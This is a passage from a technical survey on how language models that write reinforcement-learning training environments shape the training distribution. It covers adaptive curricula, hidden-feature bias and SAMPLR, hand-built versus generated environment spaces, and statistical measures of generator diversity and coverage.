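When training changes which environments the model writes, no single distribution describes the whole run. In SPADE, the share of physics environments that stated the governing formula in their opening text fell from 25% to 5%. In EvoEnv, the solver's average score on its training environments fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the generator wrote harder ones. Over the same period, the solver's accuracy on 50 unfamiliar environments from RLVE rose from 72.4% to 80.4%, so the change was useful.

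Adaptive selection also makes the distribution harder to predict than under domain randomization, because it depends on what each version of the agent finds difficult. Two agents that start with the same generator may train on different worlds. These systems therefore keep part of the mixture fixed. Mitsides and colleagues reserve 20% of the training budget for the unmodified game. EvoEnv doesn't retire an original seed if that would push the seeds below 20% of the active pool.

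Selection can also favor environments where success depends only on luck. If the task is to call a coin toss, the agent's success rate stays at 0.5 however long it trains, so learnability stays at its maximum. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest also measuring whether the success rate is changing. PAIRED's regret estimate has a similar flaw. If each agent calls five tosses, the antagonist's best result is almost always 1 and the protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.5. The true regret is zero, because no policy could do better than chance.

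### Hidden features and distorted beliefs

Adaptive selection can also give an agent wrong expectations about things it cannot see. For example, a self-driving car can learn to drive as if ice were common. Jiang and colleagues call the cause, a mismatch between training and true frequencies, curriculum-induced covariate shift.

They demonstrated the problem in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, and the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10. The agent can't tell which fruit is correct, so it should always choose the banana, which has an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. But if the apple is correct in more than 77% of training levels, choosing the apple gives a higher average reward in training.

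A regret-based curriculum kept changing these odds. An agent that prefers bananas has high regret in levels with apples, so the curriculum selects more apple levels until the agent switches, and then the reverse happens. Agents trained this way did worse than agents trained on random levels. The problem went away when the researchers fixed the apple's share at 70% and let the curriculum control only the rooms, a method they call naive grounding.

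Naive grounding has its own cost, because the curriculum can no longer give the agent extra practice with rare hidden events such as ice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed a correction called SAMPLR. In their driving experiment, it works as follows:

1. The curriculum picks a track on which the agent has high estimated regret.
2. The agent chooses an action from what it has observed so far.
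3. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state, but redraws the ice according to its true probability given the agent's history.
4. The second simulator carries out the action, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state.

The curriculum thus controls which situations the agent practises, but what happens next in each one still follows the true distribution. In the experiment, each track's ice rate is drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which averages about 6%. Suppose the car has found ice on 4 of the first 10 sections. Bayes' rule then gives the next section a (1 + 4) ÷ (16 + 10) chance of ice, or 19%. If a curriculum had drawn ice rates evenly between 0 and 100%, an agent without the correction would learn to expect a 42% chance.

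Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the corrected outcomes is also optimal under the true distribution, in every situation that training covers. They then test agents on long Formula 1 tracks. The table shows average returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
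| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

The uncorrected curriculum did worst in every row because it showed drivers too little ice, whereas the curriculum in the original example made them too cautious. Returns are higher on clear tracks, and the regret estimates apparently were too, so the curriculum favoured those tracks. A developer therefore can't safely assume which way a curriculum will distort the distribution of a hidden feature.

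Generated code can easily create the same problem. For instance, DiCode's levels can change how much damage enemies do, but the agent receives an encoding only of the level's goal, not of its altered combat rules. If many levels weaken the enemies, the agent may start fights it can't win in the real game. The 20% of training in the unmodified game reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Besides the true frequencies of the hidden features, SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to any state. A generated Python program can often do this, because copying its variables copies its state. Redrawing the hidden features is hard when whole programs vary, because it requires the probability of every program that could have produced the agent's history, and nobody can list those programs.

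Naive grounding is more practical than SAMPLR and did as well on realistic tracks. A developer could let the generator and the curriculum vary everything visible but separately set how often each hidden value occurs. An invented game has no true frequencies to copy, so someone would have to choose them.

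## The view that people should keep an explicit environment space

Naive grounding works only if the simulator has a separate setting for each hidden feature. Some researchers want such settings for the whole distribution, with people specifying which environments are possible and how often each kind appears. A language model may still help write the code.

The main argument is that developers can inspect and correct a written distribution, and compare it with the conditions the agent will face. Suppose that every maze in a simulator has one door, and the code locks it half the time. A developer can read that number and change it. She can also allow for a known difference between training and deployment. If μ is the training distribution and ν is the distribution in deployment, then

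$$V_\nu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\nu(\theta)}{\mu(\theta)}\,U_\theta(\pi)\right],$$

provided that μ gives some probability to every level that can occur under ν. Suppose that locked doors make up only 10% of those in deployment and the mazes are otherwise alike. Locked mazes then get a weight of 0.2 and open ones a weight of 1.8. An agent that solves 60% of locked mazes and 90% of open ones averages 75% in training, but the developer can expect 87% in deployment.

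When a model writes each maze as a separate program, nobody can compute μ(θ). The developer would have to think of checking the doors, then estimate the share of locked doors from a sample of programs.

### Hand-built families of problems

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 families of reasoning problems by hand. Each family has a text template, a program that generates problems and a program that scores answers. A difficulty level d controls the generator. In the sorting family, for example, the list to sort has about 3 × 1.1^d numbers, or 3 at level 0 and 20 at level 20. Each training problem comes from a family chosen uniformly at random, at a difficulty drawn from a window of at most four adjacent levels. Once the model gets at least 90% of answers right at the window's top level, the window moves up by one.

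The researchers tested whether more families help by setting aside 50 of them and training four language models on nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 others. The smallest collection contained only multiplication, and the next added division, sorting and a number game. All four models were more accurate on the 50 unseen families with each larger collection. A single family can generate unlimited problems, so the gain did not come from having more data.

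However, the experiment used only one sequence of collections, and the two smallest consisted mostly of arithmetic. Some of the gain may come from adding families that resemble the test families. For example, the largest training collection includes CountdownEqual, which has a similar name to the unseen family CountdownClose.

Results on outside benchmarks are mixed. Training on all 400 families raised one small model's average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.49 points and took more than three times the computing time. In the EvoEnv experiments, training on the same suite lowered a different model's average.

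Even here, parts of the distribution are implicit. In one family, the task is to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. The generator puts the points in a random order and links each to the next, which guarantees a solution, then adds random extra links. If the number of extra links is fixed and all choices of them are equally likely, a network with ten such routes is ten times as likely to appear as one of the same size with a single route. This bias comes from how the generator builds networks, not from an explicit rule in the code.

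The mix of subjects also depends on how many families the researchers wrote about each. More than 70 of the 400 family names contain the word "Counting", and one family is called "Maze". With uniform sampling, counting problems make up at least 17.5% of the draws and the maze family 0.25%. Many of the families came from programming competitions, so the tastes of contest organizers also affect the mix. But anyone can see these imbalances in the list and change the weights.

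### A model that writes the sampler

A language model can write a generator of this kind too. Such a generator, or sampler, is a program that produces many worlds from a few settings, whereas an environment is a single world, perhaps with some randomness inside it. EvoEnv's programs are samplers in this sense, as are those in *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026). *ReSyn* gave a model about 100 keywords and asked it to write eight samplers for each. Checks by a language model removed many of them, and so did a test of whether problems get harder as the difficulty setting rises. The remaining 418 samplers produced 16,000 training problems.

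In one published example, the task is to find the path with the lowest total across a grid of random numbers, and the difficulty setting determines the grid's size. At difficulty 2, the grid is 4 × 4 and each cell holds a number from 1 to 9, which allows about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ different grids. But every path runs from the top left to the bottom right and moves only right or down, so only 20 routes are possible. The model that wrote the sampler fixed those rules in the code, and no setting changes them.

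Suppose a language model writes a maze sampler that takes wall density as a parameter, starts the agent in the top left corner, and always puts the goal in the bottom right. A developer who generates 1,000 mazes at each of five densities gets 5,000 different-looking mazes with the goal in the same place. If the goal were placed uniformly at random among the 169 interior tiles, it would land there in about one maze in 169. The developer can control wall density, but the goal's position is still fixed by the code the model wrote.

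A sampler can make such a habit more damaging. Suppose the model puts the goal in the corner in 80% of the programs it writes. If it writes 1,000 mazes separately, about 200 will have the goal elsewhere, and an agent that always heads for the corner will fail in those. If it writes one sampler that generates all 1,000, it chooses only once. The expected share of corner goals is still 80%, but there is now an 80% chance that every maze has the goal in the corner. Using ten independently written samplers would reduce that chance to about 11%.

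But the habit is much easier to find and fix. The developer has to read one short program instead of 1,000, and can replace the corner with a random tile by changing a line or two of code.

The explicit parameter needs checking as well. Suppose the sampler picks a wall density of 20% or 40% with equal probability, and starts again with a new density whenever the maze has no route to the goal. If 90% of the sparse mazes have a route but only 15% of the dense ones do, the agent will see, on average, six sparse mazes for every dense one.

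### Descriptions and restricted languages

A model can also describe an environment in a fixed format before anyone writes code for it. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a format with three layers. BaseEnv contains the state, the effects of actions, the reward and the conditions for ending an episode. ObsEnv determines how much of the state the agent can observe, and SkinEnv turns those observations into text or images. A language model specifies all three in a structured file, and coding agents then write the programs. The researchers built these environments mainly to compare ways of improving agents, but the method could also supply training environments.

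They tried it on 100 themes. Of the resulting environments, 90% ran, 96.7% of those could generate valid levels, and 74.7% of those passed a reliability check, for an overall success rate of 65%. Each environment cost $4.12 on average. The check discards an environment if a weaker language model consistently earns more reward in it than a stronger one. This should remove environments where reward is close to random, but it might also remove some where the stronger model's expectations mislead it.

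With these layers, people can change one part of an environment and keep the rest. In one experiment, performance fell by 68.8% when Zhang and colleagues reversed what the descriptions implied, as if poison restored health, without changing the rules.

Yet in their final set of 36 environments, agents scored higher on average in the eight with misleading descriptions (40.7%) than in the others (34.9%). The researchers think the generation process had made those eight simpler. If so, the environment space made the type of description explicit but not its link with difficulty.

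The published file for a Connect Four game shows that a written description is useful, but that someone still has to check that the program matches it. The file specifies an empty board and a first move for the agent in every level, so a reader can see that the agent never practises from a half-finished game or as the second player. The file also allows the opponent some randomness, between 0 and 0.1. But the published function that picks the opponent's move takes only the board as input, so this setting must act elsewhere in the code or have no effect.

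*Autoverse* (Earle and Togelius, 2024) avoids that mismatch by making the description itself executable. Its games take place on a grid, and each rule replaces one small pattern of tiles with another, as in a cellular automaton. For example, a rule can make the player disappear when it overlaps with lava. Such rules can express mazes, dungeons and box-pushing puzzles.

The language limits which games are possible, and a search process determines which of them appear. The process starts from a simple maze, randomly changes the rules, rewards and map, and favours games in which a search algorithm needs many steps to find the best solution. Most of the resulting games were chaotic, with most of the grid changing at every step. Earle and Togelius suggest that chaotic games score well partly because the algorithm rarely meets the same state twice. Although the language was fully explicit, selecting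 for this measure of difficulty produced mostly games that people would find hard to interpret.

Another advantage of explicit rules is that the agent can observe them. Agents that imitated the search algorithm's solutions scored about 166 on new games when they could observe the rules and 152 when they could not. The reported spread was about 16 points for each, so the evidence is weak. In principle, the training prior matters less for an agent that can observe the rules.

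An explicit environment space may still need adaptive selection, because sampling uniformly from it can produce mostly impossible tasks. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) specifies tasks as reward machines, which are diagrams of the steps an agent must complete, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. These diagrams have an unambiguous meaning, unlike instructions in ordinary language. But sampling tasks and levels separately produced mostly impossible combinations, such as a task involving a red door in a level with no doors. Agents trained on these samples solved almost nothing, while regret-based selection from the same space worked much better.

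### Tasks from real repositories

Developers can also take tasks from existing software projects, so that task frequencies come partly from work people have done. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) processed 6 million pull requests (proposed code changes) from 5,200 repositories to produce 100,000 verified tasks. The report on the language model *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, built from real reports of software problems and the changes that addressed them. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the change that the project accepted serves as the reference solution.

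A developer can list the repositories and count how many tasks come from each. But the 100,000 tasks of Zhao and colleagues amount to only 1.7% of the pull requests they started with, so the mix of tasks depends heavily on the selection rules. Language model agents also set up the software and wrote the tests and problem descriptions, so the models' habits could affect the tasks too.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) selects only projects that have their own tests, at least five implementation files and fewer than 40,000 lines of Python. It excludes projects that need a graphical interface, an external service or special hardware. These requirements are sensible for automated training, but an agent trained only on the selected projects would get no practice repairing programs with graphical interfaces.

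The installation tool also affects which projects remain. *EnvAgent* (2026) compares tools on 54 repositories. Its own system got an average of 43.5 of them running, compared with 23.5 for two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. If installation fails mostly on projects with unusual dependencies, a weaker tool will make those projects rarer in training, much as the executability filter made moving mazes rarer.

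Seeding also works with samplers. *SCALER* (2026) starts from existing programming problems and adds a generator that produces new instances at a chosen difficulty. People supply the problems, but the generator still determines which instances are common.

### Narrow spaces and deliberate extension

The usual objection is that people cannot write enough environments by hand. He and colleagues argue that hand-built suites offer limited variation and produce repetitive problems because each new environment takes manual work. A fixed space can also run out of useful problems. When Zeng and colleagues limited a family of environments to its two easiest levels, the model eventually mastered them and stopped learning. Using difficulty levels from 0 to 100 avoided this, but training was inefficient because most of the problems were unsuitable for the model.

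Their moving window solves the saturation problem within a family, since difficulty has no upper limit, but sorting a longer list still follows the same rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between adding tasks under fixed rules and adding environments with different rules, which change what the agent can do, what it observes, how the world responds or what feedback it gets. Difficulty settings mostly add tasks, so a developer who wants new rules has to add new families.

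Defenders of explicit spaces reply that developers can do this deliberately. A developer who notices that no family involves hidden information can add one and choose its weight, rather than hope that a language model writes one. The main drawback is the expert time required. Zeng and colleagues tried to have language models write their environments, but found it hard to get clear instructions, varied problems and reliable scoring without human help. They concluded that writing all 400 environments by hand was worth the effort.

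AutoEnv offers a compromise that takes less work, in which a model proposes a theme and a person reviews it before the coding starts. One theme began as a dream with strange rooms, coloured doors and perhaps a key. After a reviewer asked for precise rules, the model specified up to three doors per room, a limit of 40 steps, and a key placed in a random room each episode. Without the review, the coding agents might have put the key in the same room every time.

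Environments from reviewed themes passed all the checks 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. There were only 25 reviewed themes, and a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The reviewers also worked only on themes that a language model had proposed, so any kind of environment the model never proposed would still be missing unless a person thought of it.

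## Whether the distribution can be measured

A reviewer cannot see the environments that a generator never proposes, but a sample of its programs contains some evidence of how much it leaves out, and statistical methods can use that evidence to estimate the amount. Each method depends on a choice about which environments count as the same, and several also assume that one program has no effect on the next.

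### Exact probabilities

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the probability of a given program text exactly by multiplying its token probabilities. If each token in a 300-token program has a probability of 0.9, the program's probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If a company sells access to a model without revealing its token probabilities, outsiders can only sample its outputs.

The probability of an environment is the sum of the probabilities of all the equivalent programs that implement it, and no general procedure can determine which programs are equivalent. Some cases are easy to check. If two maze programs track only which of 169 tiles the agent is on and which of four directions it faces, a checker can compare them in all 676 states. Larger programs soon have too many states for this.

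A developer who finds a rule about locked doors in an environment's code may still be unable to tell whether an agent could ever meet a locked door. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage*, a paper on software testing, that no method can decide in general whether a given part of a program can ever run.

Partial sums bound an environment's probability. The total probability of texts known to implement it is a lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of texts known not to implement it is an upper bound. But a million texts with probabilities of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ each add up to only 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the true value could still be almost anything between 0 and 1.

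Exact probabilities are more useful for small choices inside a program. A developer can give the model a maze program that is written up to the line that places the goal, then compare the probability of the bottom right corner with that of a random tile. This could reveal a bias before the model has written a single maze. But the result applies only to that half-written program, and the developer must already suspect that the goal's position is biased.

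### What a sample leaves out

To get a broader picture, developers have to sample the generator's output. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of draws to estimate the probability that the next draw will be of a new kind. If 1,000 sampled programs fall into 400 kinds, 180 of which appear once, the chance that the next program will be of a new kind is about 18%.

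The reasoning is short. A kind with probability p is absent from n draws and then turns up in the next one with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. It appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding over all kinds gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{unseen mass after } n \text{ draws}]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{kinds seen once in } n+1 \text{ draws}]}{n+1}.$$

This holds regardless of how many kinds of environment exist or how common they are. But the draws must be independent and come from one fixed context, as *Forking* (2026) points out.

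*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites an error bound that holds for every distribution. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth after 1,000 draws and within 1.6 after 100,000. These are worst-case margins. If 60 kinds appeared exactly twice in the example, the usual large-sample approximation gives a margin of about 3 points.

If the unseen kinds of environment have a total probability of 18%, there might be 1,800 of them with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, or 1.8 million with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The estimator does not distinguish between these cases or identify the missing kinds.

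The total number of kinds can be estimated by dividing the number seen by the share of the mass they cover, which gives 400 ÷ 0.82, or about 488. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) starts from this formula to count the different meanings among a language model's answers. The formula assumes that all kinds are equally common, and it tends to underestimate the total when they aren't. Small samples are also a problem. If there are only five meanings, and the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on, ten answers will miss one of the five on average.

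The formula gives no useful estimate if every draw belongs to its own kind. If "kind" means the exact program text, almost every draw is unique and the estimated unseen mass is close to 100%. With the four broad kinds used earlier, 1,000 draws would contain many examples of each, and the estimate would be zero. Each estimate is correct under its definition of "kind".

### Extrapolating to a larger sample

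A developer may also want to know how many new kinds a larger sample would contain. If f₁ kinds appeared once, f₂ twice and so on, the classical estimate for another t × n draws is

$$\widehat{U}(t)=t f_1-t^2 f_2+t^3 f_3-t^4 f_4+\cdots$$

If f₁ = 180, f₂ = 60, f₃ = 30 and f₄ = 20, and the series stops after four terms, the estimate for another 1,000 draws (t = 1) is 130 new kinds. For another 3,000 draws (t = 3), it is −810, which is impossible for a count. One more kind seen four times would change that second estimate by 81. *UCS* (2026), which uses such estimates to choose examples for a model's prompt, therefore smooths the series and cuts it off.

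*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applied a smoothed version to language models' output. Its method, KnowSum, queries a model many times, discards invalid answers, groups equivalent ones, counts how often each group occurs and extrapolates from the counts. One test asked models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems. GPT-3.5 named 868 distinct theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated total was higher for GPT-4o (1,189) than for GPT-3.5 (1,064), because more of GPT-4o's theorems appeared rarely in its answers. Counting only the kinds seen so far can therefore rank two generators in the wrong order.

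Li and colleagues' open-ended tests are closer to the task of writing training environments. Nine models each answered 1,000 separate requests to name an application of language models, and 1,000 to invent a job they might like. The researchers grouped the answers by embedding and estimate that most of the models had given about 23% of the distinct answers they could give. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, named 696 applications out of an estimated 3,013.

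I would not put much weight on 23%.

The share was almost the same for a model that had produced 131 different jobs and one that had produced 770. Li and colleagues found the method accurate on held-out theorems and diseases for up to three times the original sample, but the 23% comes from extrapolating to 100 times the sample. At that size, the smoothing largely determines the result, because the weight on kinds seen once approaches a fixed number (6, 8 or 10 in the tests on theorems and diseases). The estimate therefore levels off whether or not the model would keep producing new kinds.

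The 20 theorems in one response were not independent draws either, because a model that has just named the Pythagorean theorem usually won't name it again. An archive in the prompt has the same effect on a larger scale.

### When earlier programs affect later ones

The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass can be too high or too low when a generator's draws depend on its earlier ones. Suppose a generator can write 1,000 kinds of environment and obeys an instruction never to repeat one. After 1,000 draws, it has written each kind once, so the estimate is 100%, although no kinds are left. Suppose another generator imitates its archive and writes 1,000 card games of five kinds. Every kind appears many times, so the estimate is zero, but a fresh run from the same weights might produce mazes.

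Software testers have the same difficulty with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. A greybox fuzzer saves each input that reaches new code and alters the saved inputs to make more, much as a generator builds on its archive. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting estimation error adaptive bias and warns that it can make estimates too high or too low.

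The evidence on its size is mixed. *STADS* (2018) reported good estimates in a preliminary study of one such fuzzer. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators substantially understated the chance of new discoveries. An engineer who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than planned to reach an acceptable risk.

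The 2024 method shuffles the results within short stretches of a run, during which the distribution changes little. It then applies the usual estimator to each stretch and extends the trend. For four of the five programs tested, its bias was at most a tenth of the existing method's.

For environments, a developer could instead freeze the archive at some point and draw many programs from that one prompt. Those draws are independent, so Good–Turing applies to them, but the estimate holds only for that moment in the run. To measure the whole process, the developer would have to repeat entire runs. If 20 runs start from scratch and 30 kinds each appear in only one of them, another run should add about 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 new kinds. This works because the runs are independent of one another, even though the programs within each run are not. However, 20 runs are expensive.

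### Effective numbers and the Vendi score

The effective number summarises how evenly the mass is spread, and it gives little weight to rare kinds. If one kind has 90% of the mass and 100 others share the remaining 10% equally, the effective number is only 2.2. An estimate from a small sample tends to be too low because it omits the kinds that the sample missed. Statisticians have corrections for this that use the Good–Turing coverage.

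Friedman and Dieng proposed the Vendi score in 2022 for cases where nobody has sorted the items into kinds. It starts from a table K of similarities between n items, with 1 for an item compared with itself. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K ÷ n, which add up to 1, then

$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

Two items with a similarity of 0 score 2, and two identical items score 1. With a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38. If all similarities are either 0 or 1, the score equals the ordinary effective number.

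The score depends heavily on the similarity function. For 100 programs, it is 4.1 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8, 7.2 if every pair has 0.7, and 19 if every pair has 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas still had a median embedding similarity of about 0.7, so 100 answers with 100 different ideas could score about 7. The score also depends on sample size. At a similarity of 0.8, it is 4.1 for 100 programs and 6.6 for 1,000, so comparisons need samples of equal size.

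### From wording to behaviour

Most pipelines measure similarity with text embeddings, as OMNI-EPIC did when it counted occupied cells. Embeddings reflect a text's subject, so OMNI-EPIC's construction site could look new even though the robot was only pushing boxes. They can also miss a real difference. For example, adding a minus sign to the reward at a maze's goal changes the program by one character, but the best policy is then to avoid the goal instead of reaching it.

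Behavioural measures avoid this by running agents in the environments. The simplest version uses a fixed policy as a probe. If a policy that always heads for the bottom right corner reaches the goal in 800 of 1,000 independently written open rooms, then about 80% of such rooms have the goal there, give or take 2.5 percentage points. This estimate requires only ordinary sampling theory, without equivalence classes or any allowance for unseen kinds. But a probe measures only the property that somebody thought to test.

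More general methods compare whole patterns of behaviour. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) describes an earlier method, Enhanced POET, which runs a set of agents in every environment and compares the resulting rankings. This requires only the agents' returns, so it could compare a maze with a card game. However, five agents can be ranked in only 120 ways without ties, and if they rank in the same order everywhere, the method can't distinguish the environments.

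The CENIE method records the states an agent has visited and the actions it took there, then fits a probability distribution to these records. A new environment counts as novel if the agent's experience in it is improbable under that distribution. Adding this measure to regret-based selection improved performance on unfamiliar environments.

CENIE works best when all the environments describe their states in the same way, as mazes from one simulator do. A grid position in a maze and a hand of cards have no natural common scale. The agent's ability also limits what CENIE can detect, since an agent that never leaves the first room gathers no evidence about the second.

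### What environments teach

Environments can also be compared by how training on them would change the agent. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the agent's expected return in environment i with respect to its weights, which points in the direction that raises the return fastest. Changing the weights by a small step εgᵢ changes the return in environment j by about ε gᵢ · gⱼ. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is therefore positive if training on one environment helps with the other, and negative if it hurts.

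In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this measure on 200 environments in which the agent sees pictures, such as grid worlds, board games and puzzles. They first showed that the number of environments is a poor guide to their value. When they trained on 256 samples from each environment, success on 30 held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160.

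A smaller experiment with six puzzles shows that training can reveal when puzzles are similar. Training on a puzzle about rotating a matrix raised an agent's accuracy on a separate spiral-matrix puzzle from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly above the 43.5% it reached after training on the spiral puzzle itself, so the two puzzles were close to interchangeable for that agent.

The same experiment shows that such similarities depend on more than the environments. When Zhu and colleagues presented the puzzles as text, keeping the same rules, a model trained on all six did only 1.3% worse on average than models trained on one each. With pictures, the gap was 10.7%, and some of the gradients conflicted strongly. Measurements made this way describe the distribution for a particular agent at a particular stage.

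Zhu and colleagues then used behaviour and gradients to choose a training set:

1. They collected 40 attempts at each environment, half from the small model they were training and half from a stronger one.
2. GPT-5 divided the attempts into abilities, such as identifying the target's position, and merged those with the same meaning. This gave 72 core abilities across the pool.
3. An algorithm added environments one at a time. It favoured those that required new abilities, and penalized similarity to environments already chosen and gradients that conflicted with theirs.

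It stopped at 30 environments, which covered all 72 abilities. The table compares this set with others on the 30 held-out environments. The last column averages the percentage changes in the two scores.

| Training set | Environments | Single-turn success | Multi-turn return | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 | n/a |
| Random choice across categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 2.2% |
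| Whole available pool | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 7.5% |
| Most varied by description embedding | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 2.8% |
| Most varied by code embedding | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 | 19.5% |
| Abilities and gradients | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 40.3% |
| The same, without the gradient penalty | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 2.8% |
| The same, without the similarity penalty | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 25.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that descriptions and code are not enough to capture the abilities an agent needs. Their results support this for descriptions, since choosing environments by description embedding did hardly better than choosing at random. The evidence against code embeddings is weaker. Without the gradient penalty, selection by abilities gained only 2.8%, compared with 19.5% for code embeddings, so most of its advantage came from avoiding conflicts between environments. Nobody tested code embeddings with the same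 penalty.

The absolute differences are also small. The full method beat code embeddings by 2.4 points on single-turn tasks. That is about two standard errors for 2,000 test problems, before allowing for variation between training runs. But the method beat random selection again with two larger models, one from a different family.

The environments came from existing collections, so the study does not estimate what a language model would write. Applying the method to a generator's output would also take a lot of compute. At 1,600 attempts per environment, the gradients for 200 environments require 320,000 attempts, and a pipeline may produce thousands of programs.

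### Comparison with a universal prior

If the generator's distribution resembled one that mathematicians already understand, developers could predict some of its properties without sampling. The obvious candidate is the universal prior, which gives a program ρ of length ℓ(ρ) bits the weight

$$w(\rho)=2^{-\ell(\rho)}.$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 10 bits longer has 1/1,024 of the weight. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. An environment's weight is again the sum of the weights of the programs that define it, and the shortest program usually contributes much of that sum. Unlike the uniform distribution, this prior works for an infinite set of programs, and it gives every computable environment some weight.

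Language models prefer simplicity in at least one setting. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, defined a small language of arithmetic expressions that generate sequences of numbers, and measured a sequence's complexity by the size of its expression. GPT-3 gave simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and the preference was stronger in larger versions. Language models with random weights had the same preference, so the preference doesn't come entirely from human text.

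Preferring simple output is different from writing short programs. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the shortest program that would produce a given sequence. On sequences taken from text, audio and DNA, Llama 3.1 405B's programs failed to reproduce the sequence 78% of the time, and GPT-4o's failed 40% of the time. Some of the programs were too simple, and others repeated the input in needlessly complicated ways. The task tests problem-solving as well as preference, and no method can find the shortest program in every case.

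Environments give further reasons to doubt that a language model's distribution resembles the universal prior. The universal prior strongly favours trivial programs, such as one that always gives a reward of 1 and stops, whereas a model told to write an interesting task will rarely produce one. In the word-guessing game, "spade" and "qzxvk" have the same number of characters, but a language model is far more likely to choose "spade" because it favours what is familiar in human writing, which is only partly a matter of brevity.

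The comparison also depends on the programming language. A standard compression technique can encode a text of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so any model's distribution gives each text a weight of about 2^(−length) in a code built from that model. So the claim that a generator follows a simplicity prior means little until someone specifies the language used to measure simplicity. Yoran and colleagues note that switching between universal languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. But a constant of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

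A predictor can recover from such a change, but an agent may not. Leike and Hutter's trap, which gives no reward after the first departure from a policy π, can be built into the universal machine that runs the programs. The new machine is an ordinary universal machine with four bits added to the start of every program. If all four are zero, it runs the rest of the program as before, and otherwise it runs the trap.

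The new machine can still run every program, and each ordinary program is only four bits longer. But the trap now has 15/16 of the weight, so the agent follows π as long as it expects to earn more than 1/16 by doing so. With 20 bits instead of four, the threshold is about one in a million.

Leike and Hutter's result means that favouring simple environments doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the choice of language determines which environments count as simple. It doesn't suggest that a language model's distribution is bad, because they chose their machine to cause the failure, while a language model learns from programs that people wrote for ordinary purposes. A real generator also has a length limit and often a top-p cutoff, so its prior isn't universal in the strict sense.

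## How far prompts, sampling settings and fine-tuning can move the distribution

Adjusting the sampling settings is the easiest way to change the distribution of environments a model writes, because it doesn't require changing the prompt or the weights.

### Tempering tokens and tempering programs

Mattei and Loureiro prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that raising the temperature always makes the outcome of a single choice less predictable. They warn that the result may not hold for a language model, which makes many choices in sequence.

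Suppose a generator's first token determines whether it writes a card game, with probability 0.9, or a maze, with probability 0.1. It can write 1,000 equally likely card games but only one maze, so the effective number of programs is 694. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the first token's probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective number falls to 312. It falls because nearly all the variety was among the card games, and the higher temperature moved probability away from them.

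Tempering whole programs has the opposite effect here. It raises the probability of each complete program to the power α = 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, card games then have 99% of the mass and the effective number is 986. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) explains the difference. If h is the text so far and v a possible next token, whole-program tempering requires

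$$p_\alpha(v\mid h)\;\propto\;p(v\mid h)^{\alpha}\sum_{u}p(u\mid h,v)^{\alpha},$$

where u runs over every possible ending. The ordinary temperature setting leaves out the sum, so it ignores how many programs lie behind each token.

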